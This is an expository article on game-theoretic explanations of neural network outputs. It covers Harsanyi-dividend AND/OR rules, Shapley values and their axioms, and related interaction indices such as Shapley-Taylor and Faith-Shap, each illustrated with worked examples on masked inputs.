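# Axiomatic, hierarchical and symbolic explanations of deep neural networks

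## Attribution, masked inputs and the search for rules

A deep neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic, using millions or billions of numbers set during training. Every step can be inspected, but the steps alone don't provide a usable reason why the network scored one sentence as positive and another as negative. The field of explainable AI tries to supply such reasons. In 2021, Jie Ren, Quanshi Zhang and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University set out an approach that explains a single output as a sum of weighted logical rules, such as "if these three words are all present, add 2 to the score". Formal requirements called axioms determine the weights, and a layered graph connects the rules that share words.

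### One sentence, 64 inputs

*Towards Axiomatic, Hierarchical, and Symbolic Explanation for Deep Models* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2021) provides the standard illustration, in which a sentiment network judges whether the sentence "sit down and take it easy" is positive or negative.

An explanation of this kind explains a single number, the score $v$. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) lets $v$ be either the logit of a class or its log odds. The logit is the raw number that the network computes for the class just before it converts its outputs into probabilities. The log odds are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the class's probability. Log odds are better suited than probabilities to adding up effects, because they can exceed 1. For example, probabilities of 0.5, 0.88 and 0.98 give log odds of 0, about 2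 and about 4.

The input variables are the units that one can keep or remove. Here they are the six words. In an image they might be patches, and in a table they might be columns. Zhang and colleagues also use regions of a three-dimensional point cloud. The person who wants the explanation chooses the variables, and this choice limits what the explanation can show. If they treat "take it easy" as one variable, the explanation can't show how its three words combine.

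Masking a word means replacing it with a baseline value that represents its absence, such as the padding token that fills unused positions in a text. Choosing a baseline value that represents absence fairly is hard, and the weights depend on the choice. Each of the six words is either kept or masked, so there are $2^6 = 64$ masked inputs, including the full sentence and one with every word masked. Running the network on all of them gives 64 scores. For any subset $S$ of the set $N$ of all $n$ variables, $v(S)$ denotes the score when the network receives the words in $S$ and baseline values everywhere else.

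This table of scores has the form of a cooperative game. In game theory, a cooperative game consists of a set of players and a function that assigns to every subset of the players, called a coalition, the payoff its members can obtain together. Here the players are words, and $v(S)$ is the payoff of coalition $S$. The words need not have aims or strategies, because the theorems about cooperative games concern only functions from subsets to numbers. The theorems therefore hold for networks of any architecture.

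### Dividing the score among the words

The most familiar way to explain a single prediction is an attribution, which gives each input variable a number for its share of the score. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) singles out additive methods, whose numbers sum to a set total such as the prediction itself. There are many ways to divide that total, and popular methods divide it differently. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks. In that comparison, the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

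Game theory has a well-known answer, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Reveal the words one at a time in a random order, and record how much the score changes at the moment word $i$ appears. The Shapley value of word $i$ is the average of that change over all $n!$ orders, of which six words have 720. Grouping the orders by the set $S$ of words that come before $i$ gives the usual formula:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

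The fraction is the probability that exactly the words in $S$ precede $i$. What recommends the formula is that no other satisfies these four axioms together:

- *Efficiency.* The shares add up to the whole change in score between the fully masked input and the full one: $\sum_i \phi_i = v(N) - v(\emptyset)$.
- *Symmetry.* Two variables that make the same difference in every context get the same share: if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every $S$ that contains neither, then $\phi_i = \phi_j$.
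- *Dummy.* A variable that never changes the score gets nothing: if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every $S$ without $i$, then $\phi_i = 0$.
- *Linearity.* If one score is a weighted sum of two others, as when someone averages two networks, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs: if $v = c\,u + k\,w$ for two scores $u$ and $w$ and fixed numbers $c$ and $k$, then $\phi_i^{v} = c\,\phi_i^{u} + k\,\phi_i^{w}$, where the superscript names the score that is being divided.

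An axiom here is a condition used to rule out candidate explanations that don't meet it. Efficiency alone would allow an explanation to credit the entire score to one word, such as "sit". Adding symmetry and dummy rules out most such divisions of the score, and adding linearity leaves only one.

The proof starts with an all-or-nothing game, whose value is 1 if every member of some group $T$ is present and 0 otherwise. The dummy axiom gives players outside $T$ nothing, symmetry gives the members of $T$ equal shares, and efficiency makes each share $1/|T|$. Every game with $v(\emptyset) = 0$ is a unique weighted sum of such games, so linearity determines its shares too. (A network's score on the fully masked input is rarely zero, but one can subtract it first.) The proof thus breaks the score into all-or-nothing pieces, one for each group of words, and then combines the pieces into one number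 per word.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) brought this reasoning to machine learning under the name SHAP and gave their own uniqueness theorem for additive attributions. Such theorems are persuasive only to the extent that their axioms are, and Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two conflicting methods is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. The theorems also take $v$ as given, so they don't determine how to represent an absent word.

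### What one number per word leaves out

Ren and colleagues give an example in which the words "take", "it" and "easy" together add 2.0 to a network's score because they form a phrase that means "calm down". Masking any one of them removes the whole 2.0. If nothing else in the sentence mattered, each word would have a Shapley value of about 0.67. The Shapley values would be the same for a different network in which each word adds 0.67 on its own and the phrase means nothing special. Masking "easy" would distinguish the two networks, since it would lower the first network's score by 2.0 and the second's by 0.67.

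The attribution has lost an interaction, which is an effect of a set of variables that the effects of its smaller subsets do not account for. For two variables, the interaction is their joint effect minus the effect of each alone. The simplest way to write an interaction is as an AND rule, a set of variables with a weight that is added to the score only if all of them are present. The number of variables in a rule is its order, so {take, it, easy} with weight 2.0 is a rule of order 3.

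Giving each variable a single number can hide how a network combines its inputs, as three networks with inputs a, b and c show. In the first, the score is the sum of three AND rules: a alone adds 1, b and c together add 2, and all three together add a further 3. In the second, each variable adds 2. The third adds 6 when all three variables are present and nothing otherwise.

| Variables kept | Three AND rules | 2 for each variable | 6 for all three together |
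|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| a, b | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| a, c | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| b, c | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| a, b, c | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Shapley values of a, b, c** | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 |

In the left-hand column, a gets its own 1 plus a third of the 3, while b and c each get half of the 2 plus a third of the 3. These Shapley values are correct, but they measure only fair shares, which happen to be the same for three very different networks, so someone who wants to know what the network will do when a word is missing needs the rules.

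AND rules have a counterpart for words that can stand in for one another. In "a dull, tedious film", either adjective may be enough to lower the score, and the other may then change little. An OR rule captures this: its weight is added to the score if at least one of its variables is present. Zhang and colleagues put both kinds into one formula. For a masked input $x'$, the explanation predicts the score

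$$h(x') = \sum_{S} I_S^{\text{and}}\,\mathbb{1}_{\text{and}}(S \mid x') + \sum_{S} I_S^{\text{or}}\,\mathbb{1}_{\text{or}}(S \mid x'),$$

where each $I_S$ is a weight and each $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if $x'$ triggers the rule and 0 if it does not. The 2021 paper had only the AND half. Its vocabulary was different too: what Zhang and colleagues now call an interaction appears there as a "causal pattern" or an "interactive concept". The cause in question is the presence of words in the network's input and the effect is a change in its score. Nothing follows about what makes people calm.

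### Axiomatic, symbolic, hierarchical

The title of the 2021 paper contains three adjectives, and each sets a different standard.

The weights in an *axiomatic* explanation follow from stated conditions, so two people who accept the conditions and mask words in the same way must arrive at the same rules. Ren and colleagues prove that their weights satisfy seven axioms, four of which share their names with Shapley's axioms. They also prove the stronger result that only one set of AND weights makes the rules reproduce the network's score on every masked input. Those weights are the Harsanyi dividends, which the economist John Harsanyi introduced into game theory in 1963. One computes them by adding and subtracting the network's scores on masked inputs.

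*Symbolic* describes the form of the explanation and does not imply that there are symbols somewhere inside the network. Each rule is a discrete condition that a given input either triggers or does not, so a reader can use the list of rules to calculate by hand the score for any masked version of the sentence. Zhang and colleagues hold that the network as a whole encodes each interaction, and they contrast their work with mechanistic interpretability, which studies the roles of individual neurons and circuits. An engineer can therefore learn from a large weight on {take, it, easy} that the phrase matters, but not where in the network to look for it.

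The word *hierarchical* already had a different use in the field. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2020) gave importance scores to phrases as well as single words, to show how a language model handles things like negation. Ren and colleagues use the word for a graph that builds rules out of shared parts. If "it" and "easy" appear together in several rules, the pair becomes its own node, and the rule for "take it easy" is rewritten as "take" plus that node. The result is an And-Or graph, with words at the bottom, groups of words above them and a sum of weights at the top. Grouping the words shortens the description without changing any of the weights.

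The rules are useful only if they are sparse, meaning that most of their weights are close to zero. Six words allow 64 possible AND rules (counting the empty set, whose weight is the score with everything masked), so a complete list of rules is as long as the table of scores it explains. Without sparsity, the list only replaces 64 numbers with 64 others, which explains very little. Ren and colleagues report that for most of their networks, 10 to 100 rules were enough for a good approximation.

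### From distilled models to sparse concepts

That fourth standard later became the focus of the paper's title. The group posted the paper on 11 November 2021, and by the sixth version, of April 2023, it was called *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*. The old title described a kind of explanation, whereas the new one claims that trained networks contain a small number of concepts, which takes much more evidence to establish. By the time the computer vision conference CVPR published the paper that June, Ren, Li and colleagues (2023) had also softened the abstract, replacing the preprint's "causal graph" with "graphical model".

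Before 2021, symbolic explanations of networks usually came from distillation, which means training a simpler model on the outputs of a complicated one. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, distilled a network that recognises handwritten digits into a tree of yes-or-no decisions, each based on a learned filter over the image. The explanation of a classification is the list of filters on the path from the root to the leaf. The tree reached 96.76% accuracy, against 94.45% for a tree trained without the network's help and 99.21% for the network. The tree and the network must therefore have given different answers on at least 2.45% of the test images. Frosst and Hinton acknowledged that the tree "works in a completely different way", and they meant people to use it in place of the network.

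Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, instead distilled networks for tabular data into sums of curves, one per column. Each curve shows how a column affects the prediction across its whole range, whereas an attribution covers only a single input. On five data sets the curves matched the networks at least as closely as three other global summaries did. The method is weakest on interactions between columns, because a sum of one-column curves captures only the part of an interaction that looks additive and leaves the rest unexplained. Adding terms for pairs and triples of columns raises accuracy, but Tan and colleagues found the result harder to read.

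Ren and colleagues object that explainers of this sort mostly learn to fit the network's output and may not reflect its internal logic. The objection is fair, though their own method also uses only the network's outputs. Distillation trains a new model to approximate those outputs on average over a data set. Ren and colleagues instead take one input and, without training a substitute model, compute the only AND weights for which the full set of rules gives the network's exact score on all $2^n$ masked versions of that input.

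## How matching every masked output yields weighted AND rules

Ren and colleagues make one demand of the list of rules as a whole. Whichever words someone masks, the rules that the masked sentence still triggers must add up to the score that the network gives it. An AND rule needs all of its variables, so if $T$ is the set of variables kept, the triggered rules are exactly the subsets of $T$. With $I(S)$ for the weight of the rule on the set $S$, the demand is

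$$v(T) = \sum_{S \subseteq T} I(S) \quad \text{for every } T \subseteq N.$$

This property is universal matching, which Ren and colleagues called "objectiveness" in 2021 and "faithfulness" in later versions. For "sit down and take it easy", it gives 64 equations, one for each masked sentence, in 64 unknown weights, one for each possible rule. The equations have a single solution because one can solve them one at a time, from the smallest sets of unmasked words upwards, and each new equation contains only one weight that is still unknown.

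### Solving for the weights

Start with every word masked. The empty set has no subset but itself, so $I(\emptyset) = v(\emptyset)$. This is a constant that forms part of every score and tells us nothing about any particular word. Now keep one word, $i$. Its equation is $v(\{i\}) = I(\emptyset) + I(\{i\})$, so $I(\{i\}) = v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset)$, the change in score when that word appears alone. With two words kept, the same steps give

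$$I(\{i,j\}) = v(\{i,j\}) - v(\{i\}) - v(\{j\}) + v(\emptyset).$$

The last term is needed because $v(\{i\})$ and $v(\{j\})$ both include the constant, and subtracting both removes it once too often.

In general, the weight of a rule is whatever remains of the score on $S$ after one subtracts the weights of all the smaller rules inside $S$. Substituting the earlier results into each new equation leads to a formula that uses only the network's outputs:

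$$I(S) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(L).$$

This is the Harsanyi dividend. The exponent counts how many members of $S$ are missing from $L$, so an output is added if that number is even and subtracted if it is odd. For the phrase "take it easy", the dividend is the score with all three words, minus the scores for the three pairs, plus the scores for the three single words, minus the score with everything masked. The other three words of the sentence stay masked throughout. A rule of order 3 therefore needs 8 outputs, and a rule of order 10 needs 1,024.

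To check that these weights match every output, fix a set $T$ and add up the formula over all $S$ inside $T$. A given output $v(L)$ appears once for every $S$ that lies between $L$ and $T$. If $T$ has $k$ more variables than $L$, there are $\binom{k}{m}$ such sets with $m$ more variables than $L$, and each contributes the sign $(-1)^m$. The total coefficient of $v(L)$ is

$$\sum_{m=0}^{k} \binom{k}{m} (-1)^m = (1-1)^k,$$

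which is 0 whenever $k \geq 1$ and 1 when $k = 0$. Everything cancels except $v(T)$.

Uniqueness takes a few more lines. Suppose that someone proposes other weights $J(S)$ that also match every output, and let $D(S) = J(S) - I(S)$. Subtracting one set of matching equations from the other gives $\sum_{S \subseteq T} D(S) = 0$ for every $T$. For the empty set this means $D(\emptyset) = 0$. Now assume that $D$ is zero for every set with fewer than $m$ variables, and take a set $T$ with $m$. All the terms in its equation vanish except $D(T)$, so $D(T)$ is zero too. By induction $D$ is zero everywhere, and the proposed weights were the Harsanyi dividends all along. Ren and colleagues give a longer version of the same induction. (As printed, it assumes the result only for sets of one size, but the argument needs it for all smaller sizes.)

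The theorem's generality limits what one can conclude from it. The proof doesn't depend on $v$ coming from a neural network, so 64 random numbers would have matching weights too. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, therefore warn that the weights could be "just a mathematical transformation" and look for evidence elsewhere. The theorem also assumes that the list contains only AND rules.

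That second assumption affects how to read a weight. Suppose that "dull" and "tedious" each lower a film review's score by 1 when alone, and that the two together also lower it by 1. Starting from a score of 0, the weight of the pair is $-1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = +1$. This positive weight cancels a penalty that the two single-word rules would otherwise count twice, and doesn't mean that the network treats "dull, tedious" as praise. One OR rule with weight −1 describes the same scores. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (Li and Zhang, 2023) uses such rules to shorten the list of rules.

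### Three inputs, worked from the outputs

The first of the three small networks described earlier, with inputs a, b and c, makes a good test, because its rules are known in advance. Suppose, though, that someone has only its eight outputs: $v(\emptyset)=0$, $v(a)=1$, $v(b)=v(c)=0$, $v(ab)=v(ac)=1$, $v(bc)=2$ and $v(abc)=6$. The formula gives these weights:

| Variables in the rule | Outputs added and subtracted | Weight |
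|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| a | 1 − 0 | 1 |
| b | 0 − 0 | 0 |
| c | 0 − 0 | 0 |
| a, b | 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 | 0 |
| a, c | 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 | 0 |
| b, c | 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 | 2 |
| a, b, c | 6 − 1 − 1 − 2 + 1 + 0 + 0 − 0 | 3 |

The calculation recovers the three rules and gives the other five possible rules a weight of zero. It also separates the effects that are combined in each output. The full input scores 6, but only 3 of that depends on having all three variables together. The other 3 is the sum of the effect of a alone and the joint effect of b and c.

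The Shapley values come from the same eight outputs. Each is the variable's average effect on the score over the six orders in which the three variables can be added. Variable a raises the score by 1 in the four orders where it comes first or second, and by 4, from 2 to 6, in the two orders where it comes last. Its Shapley value is $(1+1+1+1+4+4)/6 = 2$. Variable b adds nothing in the two orders where it comes first, nothing when it follows a alone, 2 when it follows c alone, and 5 in the two orders where it comes last. Its Shapley value is $(0+0+0+2+5+5)/6 = 2$, and c has the same value because swapping b and c changes none of the outputs.

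All three variables therefore have the same attribution, although a raises the score by 1 on its own and b raises it only when c is also unmasked. Masking a in the full input lowers the score by 4, and masking b lowers it by 5.

*Games with Identical Shapley Values* (Béal, Manea and colleagues, 2018) surveys work that measures how much the scores can vary while the Shapley values stay the same. With the score of the fully masked input set to zero, a network with $n$ variables has $2^n - 1$ other scores, and fixing the $n$ Shapley values leaves $2^n - n - 1$ independent ways to change them. That is 4 out of 7 for three inputs and 57 out of 63 for a six-word sentence.

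One of those changes adds 10 to the small network's score whenever exactly two of its three variables are present and leaves the other scores alone. The addition treats a, b and c identically, so by symmetry their Shapley values change by equal amounts. The score of the full input is still 6, so by efficiency those changes sum to zero. Each change is therefore zero, and the Shapley values remain 2, 2 and 2. Among the rules, a keeps its weight of 1, but {a, b} and {a, c} now have weight 10, {b, c} has 12, and {a, b, c} has −27. Masking any one variable from the full input now raises the score, which readers cannot infer from the Shapley values.

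### How the Shapley value divides a rule

The two kinds of explanation have a simple connection. The Shapley value of a variable is the sum of its equal shares in the rules that contain it:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{I(S)}{|S|}.$$

To prove this, we reveal the variables one at a time in a random order. By universal matching, the score at each step is the sum of the weights of the rules whose members have all appeared. When $i$ appears, the score therefore changes by the total weight of the rules that contain $i$ and whose other members have already appeared. Each of the $|S|$ members of a rule is equally likely to appear last, so $i$ adds the weight $I(S)$ with probability $1/|S|$. Summing these expected contributions over all the rules that contain $i$ gives the formula. In the small network, each variable's shares add up to 2, as before. Ren and colleagues, who credit the result to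 Harsanyi, derive it by a longer calculation with binomial coefficients and integrals.

These weights already appear in Shapley's uniqueness proof, which breaks a game into all-or-nothing pieces. The amount of each piece is the corresponding group's dividend. Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, traces the name to a paper that Harsanyi published in 1959, four years before the article that Ren and colleagues cite. In Harsanyi's account, each coalition distributes a positive or negative dividend to its members. If every coalition divides its dividend equally, each player's total is their Shapley value.

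Dividends need not be divided equally. In the weighted Shapley values that Dehez describes, the members split each dividend in proportion to fixed weights. If a counts three times as much as b or c, it gets its own 1 plus three fifths of the 3, or 2.8, and b and c get 1.6 each. Each dividend could also go entirely to whichever member comes last in a chosen order. With the order a, b, c, the players get 1, 0 and 5. Both divisions, like the equal one, add up to 6 and start from the same three rules. Someone who objects to the Shapley value as a measure of credit can therefore still accept the rules.

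### The seven properties

Universal matching already determines the weights, so the seven axioms that Ren and colleagues prove for the dividend are not needed to select them. Each axiom follows from the matching equations and rules out some way of assigning weights that a reader might find objectionable.

- *Efficiency.* The weights of all the rules sum to the score of the full input: $v(N) = \sum_{S \subseteq N} I(S)$. This is the matching equation for $T = N$. An explanation can't leave part of the score unassigned.

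- *Linearity.* If the score $u$ is the sum of two others, $u(S) = v(S) + w(S)$ for every $S$, then the weights add up in the same way: $I_u(S) = I_v(S) + I_w(S)$. The formula only adds and subtracts outputs, so it can't behave otherwise. As a result, a rule can't appear in the sum of two networks' scores if neither network has it. The property applies to the number being explained. If someone averages two networks' probabilities and then explains the log odds of the average, the weights needn't be averages too.

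- *Dummy.* A variable that adds the same amount in every context belongs to no rule with other variables. Ren and colleagues state the condition as $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S) + v(\{i\})$ for every $S$ without $i$, and conclude that $I(S \cup \{i\}) = 0$ for every such $S$. The conclusion holds only when $S$ is not empty. In a network where each variable simply adds 2, every variable meets the condition, yet each has a rule of its own with weight 2. The condition also presupposes that $v(\emptyset) = 0$, as one can see by putting the empty set in place of $S$. For a variable that never changes the score at all, which is what Shapley's dummy axiom is about, Dehez states a stronger fact: a variable has no effect in any context exactly when every rule that contains it has weight zero. An explanation therefore can't involve an irrelevant word, nor can it omit a word that matters on some masked input.

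- *Symmetry.* If $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every $S$ that contains neither $i$ nor $j$, then $I(S \cup \{i\}) = I(S \cup \{j\})$ for every such $S$. In the small network b and c meet this condition, so {a, b} and {a, c} must have the same weight. Variables a and b don't meet it, despite their equal Shapley values, because $v(a) = 1$ and $v(b) = 0$.

- *Anonymity.* Renumbering the variables renumbers the rules and leaves the weights as they were. This excludes any procedure that favours the variable that happens to come first in the list. It doesn't mean that word order is irrelevant to the network: moving the words around in the sentence creates a new input, with new outputs and new weights. Symmetry follows from anonymity, because exchanging the labels of two interchangeable variables leaves every output the same.

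- *Recursive property.* The weight of $S \cup \{i\}$ is the weight that $S$ has when $i$ is always present, minus the weight that $S$ has when $i$ is absent. To see this, split the outputs in the formula into those with $i$ and those without. In the small network, the weight of {b, c} with a always present is $6 - 1 - 1 + 1 = 5$. Without a it is 2, and the difference is the 3 that belongs to {a, b, c}. A rule of order 3 thus measures how far a third variable changes the interaction of the other two, and no other number can stand in its place.

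- *Interaction distribution.* If the score is $c$ when all the members of some set $T$ are present and 0 otherwise, then $T$ has weight $c$ and every other set has weight 0. A network that responds only to the complete phrase "take it easy" gets one rule. The dividend never spreads that effect over "take it" or "it easy", as some other measures of interaction do.

Axioms therefore play a different role here than they do for the Shapley value. An attribution describes $2^n$ scores with only $n$ numbers, so it can't reproduce them all unless every rule of order 2 or more has weight zero. Otherwise, its users have to choose what to preserve, and Shapley's axioms specify that choice. The AND rules have as many weights as there are scores, so they can reproduce every score without such a choice.

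The Shapley value also follows from other sets of axioms. *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young, 1982) keeps efficiency and symmetry but replaces linearity and the dummy axiom with strong monotonicity. This condition requires that if a player adds at least as much to every coalition in one game as in another, the player's payoff in the first game is at least as large. Only the Shapley value satisfies all three conditions. Strong monotonicity may appeal to someone who sees no reason why the shares from two separate games should add up, but that person still has to find it fair.

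The dividends also follow from two of the seven axioms, linearity and interaction distribution, without assuming universal matching. Any score is a sum of all-or-nothing scores, one for each set of variables. Interaction distribution fixes the weights for each of these scores, and linearity lets us add them up. Both derivations give the same weights, but matching is the easier requirement to assess because it only means that the list gives the right number on each masked input.

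### The rules as a causal graph

Ren and colleagues also present the rules as a causal graph with three layers. The bottom layer has a node for each input variable, which is either present or masked. Each node in the middle layer stands for a rule and switches on when all of its variables are present. The top node is the score, which is the sum of the weights of the rules that are on. In this form the rules are a structural causal model, a set of equations that compute each quantity from its direct causes. To predict the result of an intervention, one fixes the value of a variable and recalculates everything that depends on it.

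The causal language is justified for masking. The experimenter decides which variables to mask, so no hidden factor can influence both the mask and the score, and the graph exactly predicts the result of every possible mask. In the small network, masking b in the full input switches off {b, c} and {a, b, c} and lowers the score by 5. If a is already absent, masking b switches off only {b, c} and lowers the score by 2. The effect of masking a variable is the total weight of the rules it switches off, which depends on the other variables present, so the weight of a single rule is usually not the effect of any one intervention.

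The middle layer is the weakest part of the causal reading. Nobody can switch off the rule {b, c} in the full input and leave {a, b, c} on, because masking either b or c switches off both rules. The rule nodes organise the network's outputs and needn't correspond to separate mechanisms inside it. Ren and colleagues prove that if an explanation has the same output as the network on every masked version of an input, the two also have the same dividends, and they conclude that the explanation uses the same underlying reasons as the network. The proof also applies to two networks with different internal workings, so "reasons" here can only mean regularities in the outputs.

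The graph also covers only one input and one kind of change. It predicts the network's output when the baseline value replaces "easy", but not when "seriously" does. Ren and colleagues point out that another sentence may trigger other rules with other weights, so their model differs from a bag-of-words model, which gives each word the same weight in every text.

Finally, the graph describes causes of the network's output, not causes in the world. Ren and colleagues explained some networks trained on census records of income. Suppose that such a network gives a large positive weight to the pair {married, university degree} when it scores one person's chance of a high income. Replacing either entry with its baseline value would remove that weight from the score, but this wouldn't show that marriage raises the pay of graduates. Married graduates may be older on average and further on in their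 careers, and a network could learn the pair as a sign of age. The graph also has no arrows between inputs, whereas in some other causal methods someone specifies how the inputs affect each other. Masking the degree therefore leaves the person's occupation unchanged, although without the degree the person might never have entered that occupation.

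## Other axioms for interactions and what they give up

A full list of AND rules has a weight for every subset of the input variables. For a 30-word film review, that is more than a billion weights, too many to read. Several other methods cap the order of the interactions they report. With a cap of 2, the same review gets 30 numbers for single words and 435 for pairs. These numbers can match the network's score on every masked input only if every rule of order 3 or more has zero weight. Universal matching no longer determines the numbers, so capped methods use other axioms to choose them.

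### One free number

*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) starts from Shapley's four axioms, adapted to sets of variables. Efficiency requires the numbers for all reported sets, including single variables and pairs, to add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. Dummy requires a zero for every set that contains a variable with no effect. Linearity and symmetry extend directly to sets. These axioms determine a unique answer only when the cap on set size is 1.

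The four axioms do not determine unique interactions for the small network with AND rules a (+1), {b, c} (+2) and {a, b, c} (+3). If interactions are capped at order 2, the order-3 rule's weight of 3 has to go to smaller sets. By symmetry, each single variable gets the same amount $s$ from it and each pair gets the same amount $p$. Efficiency then requires $3s + 3p = 3$, or $s + p = 1$. The four axioms allow both $s = 0$, $p = 1$ and $s = -99$, $p = 100$.

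To compare the ways of choosing, it helps to measure an interaction in context. The discrete derivative of $v$ for a set $S$, when the variables in $T$ are also present, is

$$\Delta_S v(T) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(T \cup L).$$

With $T$ empty, this is the Harsanyi dividend. In the small network, the interaction between b and c is 2 without a and 5 with it, and the interaction between a and b is 0 without c and 3 with it. Each pair's dividend is its value without the third input, and the order-3 rule accounts for the increase of 3. A method limited to pairs has no order-3 rule, so it has to combine the two values for each pair into one.

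### The Shapley interaction index

Guillermo Owen proposed an index for pairs in 1972, and Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens extended it to all orders in 1999. They required linearity, symmetry, dummy and the recursive axiom, which the dividends satisfy too. What separates their index from the dividends is the number for a single variable, from which the recursion starts. Starting from $v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset)$ leads to the dividends, whereas Grabisch and Roubens started from the Shapley value and obtained

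$$I^{\text{Sh}}(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-|S|)!}{(n-|S|+1)!}\, \Delta_S v(T).$$

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) describes the same quantity by merging the members of $S$ into one player and putting all the players in a random order. The index is the average derivative at the set of variables that come before the merged player. For {b, c}, the only other variable is a, which comes first half the time, so the index is $(2+5)/2 = 3.5$. For {a, b} and {a, c}, it is $(0+3)/2 = 1.5$.

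The index does not satisfy efficiency. The Shapley values of the single variables add up to 6 and the pairs add 6.5, so the total is 12.5, while the network's score is 6. One way to restore efficiency is to subtract half of each pair's number from the Shapley value of each of its members. This leaves 0.5 for a and −0.5 each for b and c, and brings the total to 6.

Dhamdhere and colleagues object that the index inflates interactions. In a model that adds 1 for each of three variables and a further $c$ when all three are present, every pair gets $c/2$, so the pairs add up to $1.5c$. After the repair, each single variable gets $1 - c/6$, which is negative when $c > 6$, although each variable adds 1 by itself. (The paper prints $1 - c/3$, which doesn't follow from its own definition.)

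Their other example is a majority vote, which scores 1 if at least half of the variables are present and 0 otherwise. With three variables, any pair's interaction is 1 when the third variable is absent and −1 when it is present, so the index is zero for every pair. For the triple it is −2, which Dhamdhere and colleagues call "non-intuitive". As the number of variables grows, the sum of the indices over all sets diverges.

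Most of this complaint also applies to the AND rules. Their weights always add up to the score, so the total can't diverge, but for three voters the weights are 1 for each pair and the same −2 for the triple. For eleven voters, the exact list contains 1,024 rules, and the rule that needs all eleven has weight −252. The majority rule fits in one sentence, but its list of AND rules is useless to a reader, so there is a real argument for some kind of summary.

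### The Shapley-Taylor index

Dhamdhere and colleagues keep efficiency and drop the recursive axiom. To determine the free number, they add a capped form of the interaction distribution axiom. It requires that if the network responds only to the complete set $T$, any set strictly inside $T$ and smaller than the cap $k$ gets zero. For the rule {a, b, c}, this gives $s = 0$, so $p = 1$.

In general, rules below the cap keep their own weights, and a rule of order $t$ above it divides its weight equally among its $\binom{t}{k}$ subsets of size $k$. As with the dividends, linearity extends these assignments to every network, and only one index satisfies all five axioms:

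$$I^{\text{ST}}(S) = \begin{cases} \Delta_S v(\emptyset) & \text{if } |S| < k, \\[4pt] \dfrac{k}{n} \displaystyle\sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \dfrac{\Delta_S v(T)}{\binom{n-1}{|T|}} & \text{if } |S| = k. \end{cases}$$

The name comes from the Taylor series, which describes a function by its derivatives at one point plus a remainder. Here the numbers below the cap are derivatives at the fully masked input, and the numbers at the cap make up the remainder.

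In the small network, the formula gives a weight of 2/3 to the context without the third variable and 1/3 to the context with it. So {b, c} gets $\frac{2}{3}\cdot 2 + \frac{1}{3}\cdot 5 = 3$, while {a, b} and {a, c} get 1 each. The single variables get 1, 0 and 0, and all the values add up to 6.

These pair terms can reflect recognisable features of language, such as negation. Dhamdhere and colleagues applied the index to a network that scores film reviews. In the sentence "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", the negation produced an interaction equal to 0.778 of the total change in score.

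Tsai and colleagues think that the axiom gives too little credit to the lower orders, since a single variable's score depends only on its effect when every other variable is masked. They imagine eleven people working on a task that needs at least two. Each person contributes 1, but every pair loses 0.1 through friction, so a group of $m \geq 2$ produces $m - 0.1\binom{m}{2}$. One person alone produces nothing, so the Shapley-Taylor index gives each individual 0, despite what they contribute to a group. All eleven together produce 5.5, which efficiency requires the 55 pairs to share, so each pair gets +0.1 even though its friction reduces output by 0.1.

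The AND rules describe this payoff exactly but are hardly more helpful. There are 2,036 of them, with weights of 1.9 for each pair, −3 for each triple, +4 for each group of four, and so on with alternating signs up to −11 for the whole team.

### Faith-Shap

Tsai and colleagues regard the recursive and interaction distribution axioms as less natural than Shapley's four, and they replace them with a requirement of fit. The Shapley values are already the solution of a weighted regression, in which one number per variable approximates the score on every subset. Faith-Shap lets the approximation include sets of up to $\ell$ variables and minimises

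$$\sum_{S \subseteq N} \mu(S) \Bigl( v(S) - \sum_{T \subseteq S,\ |T| \leq \ell} E(T) \Bigr)^2, \qquad \mu(S) \propto \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}.$$

The fully masked and the full input have infinite weight, so the fit must be exact there, which gives efficiency. Tsai and colleagues prove that among all indices that come from such a regression, only this one satisfies the four extended Shapley axioms. In terms of the dividends $I$, the solution is

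$$E(S) = I(S) + \sum_{R \supset S,\ |R| > \ell} c_{|S|,|R|}\, I(R), \qquad c_{s,r} = (-1)^{\ell-s}\, \frac{s}{\ell+s} \cdot \frac{\binom{\ell}{s}\binom{r-1}{\ell}}{\binom{r+\ell-1}{\ell+s}}.$$

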